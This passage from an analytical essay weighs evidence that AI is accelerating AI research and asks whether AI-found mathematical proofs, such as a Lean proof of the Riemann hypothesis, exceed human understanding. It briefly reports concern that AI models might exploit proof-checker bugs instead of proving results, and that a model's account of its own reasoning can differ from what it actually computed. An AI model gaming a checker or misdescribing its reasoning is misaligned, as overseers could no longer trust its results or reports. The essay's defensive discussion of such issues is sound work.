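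The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from every developer are included. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

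If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. Progress comes from more training computation as well as from better methods. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must provide all of the acceleration, so they have to improve about two to three times as fast.
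2. Researchers need computation to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary speed-up in labour is perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well, but people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. A 12-fold speed-up would also mean that the work AI can't do, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, used to take less than a twelfth of their time.

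The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecast five days after METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's figures imply AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. The forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

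They used several methods to reach that estimate. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about what to try, gives a date of mid-2027, and extending the speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. Their full model, which includes feedback, gives February 2027.

That last date deserves the least weight. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of the model, a speed-up this large by November had a probability below 4%. Lifland and colleagues got the new date by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, so it depends on unlikely outcomes from a model that had just made a bad forecast. The methods aren't independent either, since most of them rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

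Pachocki expects something similar and suggests that a sudden rush of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. This prediction is based on what AI might contribute in the future, not on the 2026 trend, which Pachocki attributes mostly to causes other than AI.

### The evidence against it

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technologist and author Ramez Naam argues that these forecasts rest on the wrong kind of task. He compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Other forecasters' method of converting ECI scores into time horizons gives the strongest models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's own central estimate for its internal work is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9 minutes, so the converted horizon is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. When Naam compared the same models, the converted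 horizons were still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

In OpenAI's internal tests, its models' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. That is still below half, whereas in METR's tests the best models succeed half the time on tasks that take people about a week.

METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most real work. Its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), warns in its full title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong found a similar gap at Epoch AI, where none of six models, including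 the top two on the ECI, met the standard for employees on real work.

This is good evidence that benchmark horizons exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow, because a short horizon can still grow fast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on messy tasks also double every 3.6 months, they are only about 18 months behind. Going from 23% to 46% nearly triples the odds of success. If those odds halve whenever a task doubles in length, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks rose from just under an hour to about two and a half hours.

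Naam replies that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. But an 80% standard is very sensitive to bad tasks. If a quarter of the requests that staff make are impossible or too vague, no model can succeed at 80% of them. The 50% horizon would be a better test of growth.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam also argued that the feedback is too weak, estimating that the loop would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means p divided by q, the growth equation implies that the loop's current strength would give a lasting speed-up of only 11% to 25%. METR's later estimate of 1.7 times is much higher. If that speed-up lasted, p would be about 41% of q, so the loop would need to be about two and a half times stronger to sustain itself.

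By those figures, Naam underestimated the feedback but was right that it isn't yet strong enough for a runaway. But the equation assumes that p stays fixed. If AI takes over more of the work that people still do, p will rise, and the AI Futures forecast depends on this happening quickly. The forecast is better supported than Naam's view on tasks that a program can grade, but not on judgement, where Naam has the better evidence.

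### What the next year could show

The two sides expect different things in 2027, and companies or outside researchers could measure most of them.

| Measurement | If the feedback is getting stronger | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in ECI or AECI, on benchmarks chosen in advance | The pace passes three times the old rate and keeps rising | It stays near twice the old rate or falls back |
| 50% horizon on companies' own research tasks | It doubles at least every 3.6 months | It doubles more slowly, and the gap with METR's tests widens |
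| Speed-up of researchers in randomised trials | It grows with each new model, including on choosing what to study | It grows only on work that a program can grade |
| Pretraining loss for a fixed amount of computation | It falls faster than in 2026 | It falls at the same rate or more slowly |

METR has already piloted a trial of this kind in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models on a single task whose result is easy to measure. Adding a group without AI would test the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, and adding tasks such as choosing a research direction would test Naam's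 objection.

The companies would also have to publish how much computation and how many people they devote to research. Otherwise a company that simply bought more chips could look as though its AI had started to improve itself.

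## What would it mean for an intelligence to exceed human understanding?

If AI does speed up its own development, people may struggle to understand its results, the reasoning behind them, or the machine that did the reasoning. They may understand some of these but not others. A chess player can see that a program's move wins without knowing why, or learn why it wins without knowing how the program found it.

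"Beyond human understanding" can also mean, from weakest to strongest, that no human understands something yet, that no human could in a lifetime, or that no human could even with unlimited time and help.

| | No human yet | No human in a lifetime | No human in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A theorem in terms that few people have learned | A statement that takes a century to read | A statement about something humans can't form a concept of |
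| Reasoning | A new proof that nobody has studied | A proof whose shortest version fills a million pages | A proof that depends on an idea no human can grasp |
| Machine | A newly trained network | A full account of what each of 100 billion weights does | A network organised in a way that no human concept fits |

Nobody has a confirmed example for the last column. The middle column is easier to fill, since reading 100 billion weights at one per second would take about 3,200 years.

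### Can time and memory replace a better mind?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no intelligence could understand something that humans could not. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the human brain is universal in this sense, so an alien or a machine could be faster or remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers, paper and more time. He calls humans "universal explainers", and compares the belief that only superior minds can understand some of the world to a belief in the supernatural.

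The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it can't form a concept of that property. A monkey, for example, will never grasp what an electron is. McGinn thinks humans are cognitively closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He argues that people can observe their experiences only through introspection and brains only through the senses, and that neither leads to a concept that connects the two. He insists that the property is natural and that a different kind of mind might not find it mysterious, so Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural doesn't apply to his view.

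The weak step in Deutsch's argument is from computing to understanding. With enough paper, a person could work through every operation of a machine's program by hand and understand none of it, like the person in Searle's Chinese room. Deutsch can reply that this person should ask for the machine's explanation instead of copying its steps. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that every explanation can be broken into pieces a human can absorb.

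History doesn't settle whether some ideas are beyond human understanding. People have learned to reason about electrons and infinite-dimensional spaces, which evolution never prepared them for, but these successes don't show that humans can grasp every idea. Long failure is also poor evidence for McGinn's view that some problems are permanently beyond human minds, since mathematicians have failed to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years even though they understand the question.

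In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram starts from the idea that many processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only general way to find out what they will do is to run every step. Brains cope by finding exceptions where a shortcut works, and each useful concept captures one of these shortcuts. A bigger brain could hold more concepts. Human languages have roughly 30,000 common words, and adults can keep about five to seven items in working memory. A mind with millions of concepts might need one word where people need a paragraph.

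Wolfram suspects that reaching higher abstractions takes "a mixture" of education and a better brain. Humanity took a very long time to discover universal computation, but a teacher can now explain it quite easily. Most people, however, find combinators, a way of writing any program with a few abstract symbols, almost impossible to follow. He suspects combinators are beyond every brain-like system, including much larger ones. He expects that a bigger mind could give people a simplified version of its thoughts, but that people might miss many of its abstractions, as a dog does when it hears people discuss philosophy.

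The three therefore disagree about what unlimited time, paper and patient teaching would achieve. Deutsch expects them to be enough for a person to understand anything, while McGinn expects that some concepts would still never form. Wolfram expects them to help a great deal, but thinks some networks of ideas may require a brain with more capacity to navigate.

### Checking a proof that nobody understands

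Mathematics done with AI in 2026 provides some real cases for this dispute. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It states that, apart from some trivial exceptions, the function equals zero only when the real part of its input is 1/2. Number theorists already understood this statement before anyone could prove it.

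Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). That is probably more Lean than humans had ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). There was no paper to read. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

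Even so, mathematicians knew within a day that the proof was correct. In Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. One rule, for example, goes from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". To check this step, a program only has to confirm that the two Ps are identical and that the conclusion is Q. The check is the same whether P is about prime numbers or the weather. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof this way. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that a separate checker took less than 28 minutes.

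*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed eight days earlier for proofs of this kind.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics |
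| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two independent programs confirmed that the statements match |
| Could a bug in the checker let a false proof through? | Several checkers by different programmers accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one |

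Only the question about the statement requires understanding number theory, and the statement is short. The last question became more important in 2026. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner hadn't seen an AI do this without being asked to, but built one of the two formally verified checkers partly in response.

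In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which shows people why the theorem is true. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first having the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof before any human has those ideas. Their later article, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argues that a proof must be shareable and intelligible to count as one. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". On their definition, no proof could exceed human understanding, but a machine could still establish theorems with certainty by reasoning that no human follows.

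A Lean check also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying explanation is right. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written proof released with it. The theorem stands, but someone who studied the written proof would learn an argument that the computer never checked.

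Many AI proofs don't come with a computer check. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on its 372 problems, and Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which isn't unusual for research mathematics. OpenAI warned in its notes that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). For these results, mathematicians have to understand the argument, or have someone translate it into Lean, before they can be sure it works.

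### How quickly people have caught up

The Riemann proof got much shorter within days. The table is based on a mathematician who reads a line of Lean in ten seconds and a page of ordinary mathematics in an hour, and who works eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

| Version | Length | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|
| Written versions before the release | Over 250,000 pages | 125 years |
| Lean proof, 20 November | 17 million lines | 24 years |
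| "Readable" Lean rewrite, 25 November | 300,000 lines | 5 months |
| "Compact" Lean rewrite, 25 November | 76,000 lines | 5 weeks |

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce both rewrites, and the compact one passed the same kinds of check. It turned a proof too long for anyone to read carefully in a career into one that a specialist could read in a few months, so most of the original length came from how the first draft was written.

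People can read the lines of the proof without understanding them. Rubinstein has also written a guide for humans with the help of three AI systems, which had 265 pages by 22 November. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler statements, none of which it fully proves. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk on the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Torres reports that Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the proof's ideas.

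People have made more progress in understanding other results. One of OpenAI's October proofs ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of functions related to the zeta function that would have badly disrupted the expected pattern of the primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a race to simplify the proof. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant version by talking to OpenAI's Astra model, though he claims no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages while trying to use more elementary methods. Another mathematician, Bryce Kerr, rarely reads AI papers directly, and instead asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details alone, and goes back with questions when stuck.

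Computer scientists understood an AI's proof about two basic problems well enough to improve it in the paper that presented it. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the APSP problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Many researchers had assumed that no method could substantially beat about n² steps for the first and n³ for the second. An internal Anthropic model proved them wrong. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement saves only about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so its importance is theoretical. But strengthening a proof is better evidence of understanding than summarising it, because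 it requires knowing which parts can change.

People can also share ideas without a paper. Terence Tao (2026) recounts that in September the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster explained to him over the phone some of the key ideas of an AI-assisted proof about fluids. Buckmaster and Alpöge had first spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three proofs announced on the same day by how "digested" they were. By November, humans could read the proof about the Euler equations. The Navier–Stokes proof had a clear strategy but needed proper writing up, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

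These successes are a biased sample, since mathematicians publish the proofs they manage to simplify and say little about the ones they can't. For example, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians understood the strategy, but for decades afterwards nobody found a proof that a person could check by hand.

People may also stop trying. Tao (2026) worried in September that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers can already simulate fluids well, so mathematicians valued the problem mainly for the ideas they might develop while solving it.

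Long proofs by humans cause similar trouble. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft, written without AI by Alessandro Masullo, that aimed to prove the same hypothesis. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models.

### A threshold or a gradual loss?

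There may be no moment at which AI as a whole passes beyond human understanding. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no single scale ranks minds by intelligence. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman ability with errors that few humans would make. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is nearly perfect on a set of research-level mathematics problems but scores below half on some tests of professional work. On this view, people could become unable to follow an AI's number theory while still being able to correct its spreadsheets.

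The argument is weaker if different abilities rise together, as Ruan's team found they largely do in language models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that the benchmarks humans choose cover a tiny part of what a mind might do. But a system could remain uneven and still surpass humans in every subject humans care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this is unlikely while AI and human brains have such different designs.

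Within one subject, people can understand a proof's statement, its strategy, its main steps or every detail, so understanding can be lost gradually. Whether the loss looks sudden depends on how we measure understanding, as it does for abilities. For example, suppose a mathematician can follow the argument from twelve of Rubinstein's thirteen statements but can't prove the last one. She understands most of the proof but can't yet rebuild it.

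The share of results that people understand can also fall without any single result being too hard. Suppose AI produces 400 important results in one year and doubles its output annually, while people can digest 200 a year. They understand half of the first year's results but only a sixteenth of the fourth year's. From the outside, this backlog would look much like a limit of the human mind, and it would have similar effects on someone who has to act on the results.

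### What researchers can explain about the machine

People can understand a proof that Claude found without understanding how Claude works, just as they can understand a mathematician's proof without studying their brain. But the inner workings matter when people want to know whether a machine will behave the same way in other situations, or whether its account of its own reasoning is true.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, can explain some small ones almost completely, such as the network that adds numbers by rotation. In larger models they can trace parts of a calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates the answer while another works out its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described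 carrying the 1, as schoolchildren do. Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these were short tasks, whereas the search for the Riemann proof took months.

Some of the difficulty comes from features that humans don't perceive. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss images altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a network mistakes one object for another. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the networks were responding consistently to real patterns in the images. People can't see those patterns but can detect and measure them with software, the kind of help Deutsch has in mind.

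Other gaps in understanding are due to secrecy. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of OpenAI's October proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the rest, outsiders can't study how the model found the proofs, regardless of their ability.

### What would show a limit in principle

Length alone can't show that a proof is beyond human understanding. Consider the statement "these axioms cannot prove this statement in fewer than 10^100 symbols". If the axioms prove only truths, the statement must be true, because a proof that short would make it false. It can also be proved from the axioms by checking that every possible proof under 10^100 symbols fails, but doing so takes at least 10^100 symbols. No human could read that proof, yet the short argument above explains why the statement is true. Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that stronger assumptions can shorten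 proofs enormously in this way.

An intelligence exceeds human understanding only if it understands something that humans can't. A problem that no possible mind could solve doesn't meet this condition. For example, most functions of 100 bits need impractically large circuits, so they have no short explanation for anyone to find.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people can learn new ideas from a machine. They searched inside the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that didn't appear in human games, and kept only those they could teach to another copy of the program. Four grandmasters then studied example positions, and all four got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in new positions that used the same ideas. The result gives Deutsch's view limited support, because the experiment had only four players and a chess position is small enough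 to see at a glance.

A similar test for mathematics could start with a theorem that an AI has proved and that no human understands.

1. The AI teaches the proof to a group of leading specialists for several years, with as many explanations, diagrams and computer tools as they want.
2. It gives the same lessons to a second AI that has never seen the proof.
3. Examiners ask both groups to find deliberate errors, adapt the method to a new theorem and predict which assumptions they can drop. The specialists can use computers for calculation but not for ideas.
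4. The examiners repeat the tests every few months.

If the specialists' scores kept rising, the proof would be part of a backlog. If their scores levelled off near zero while the second AI passed, and this happened again with different specialists and better teaching, the evidence would favour McGinn over Deutsch. That evidence still wouldn't be conclusive, since someone might later find a simpler proof, as Barreto did for the Landau–Siegel result.

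Stronger evidence would have to explain the failure. For example, researchers might show that every proof of some theorem requires considering 40 ideas together, that no notation can break them into smaller groups, and that no amount of practice lets a human consider that many at once. Psychologists could measure the human limit, but the claim about every possible proof would be much harder to establish, for the same reason that mathematicians struggle to prove that any particular function needs a large circuit.
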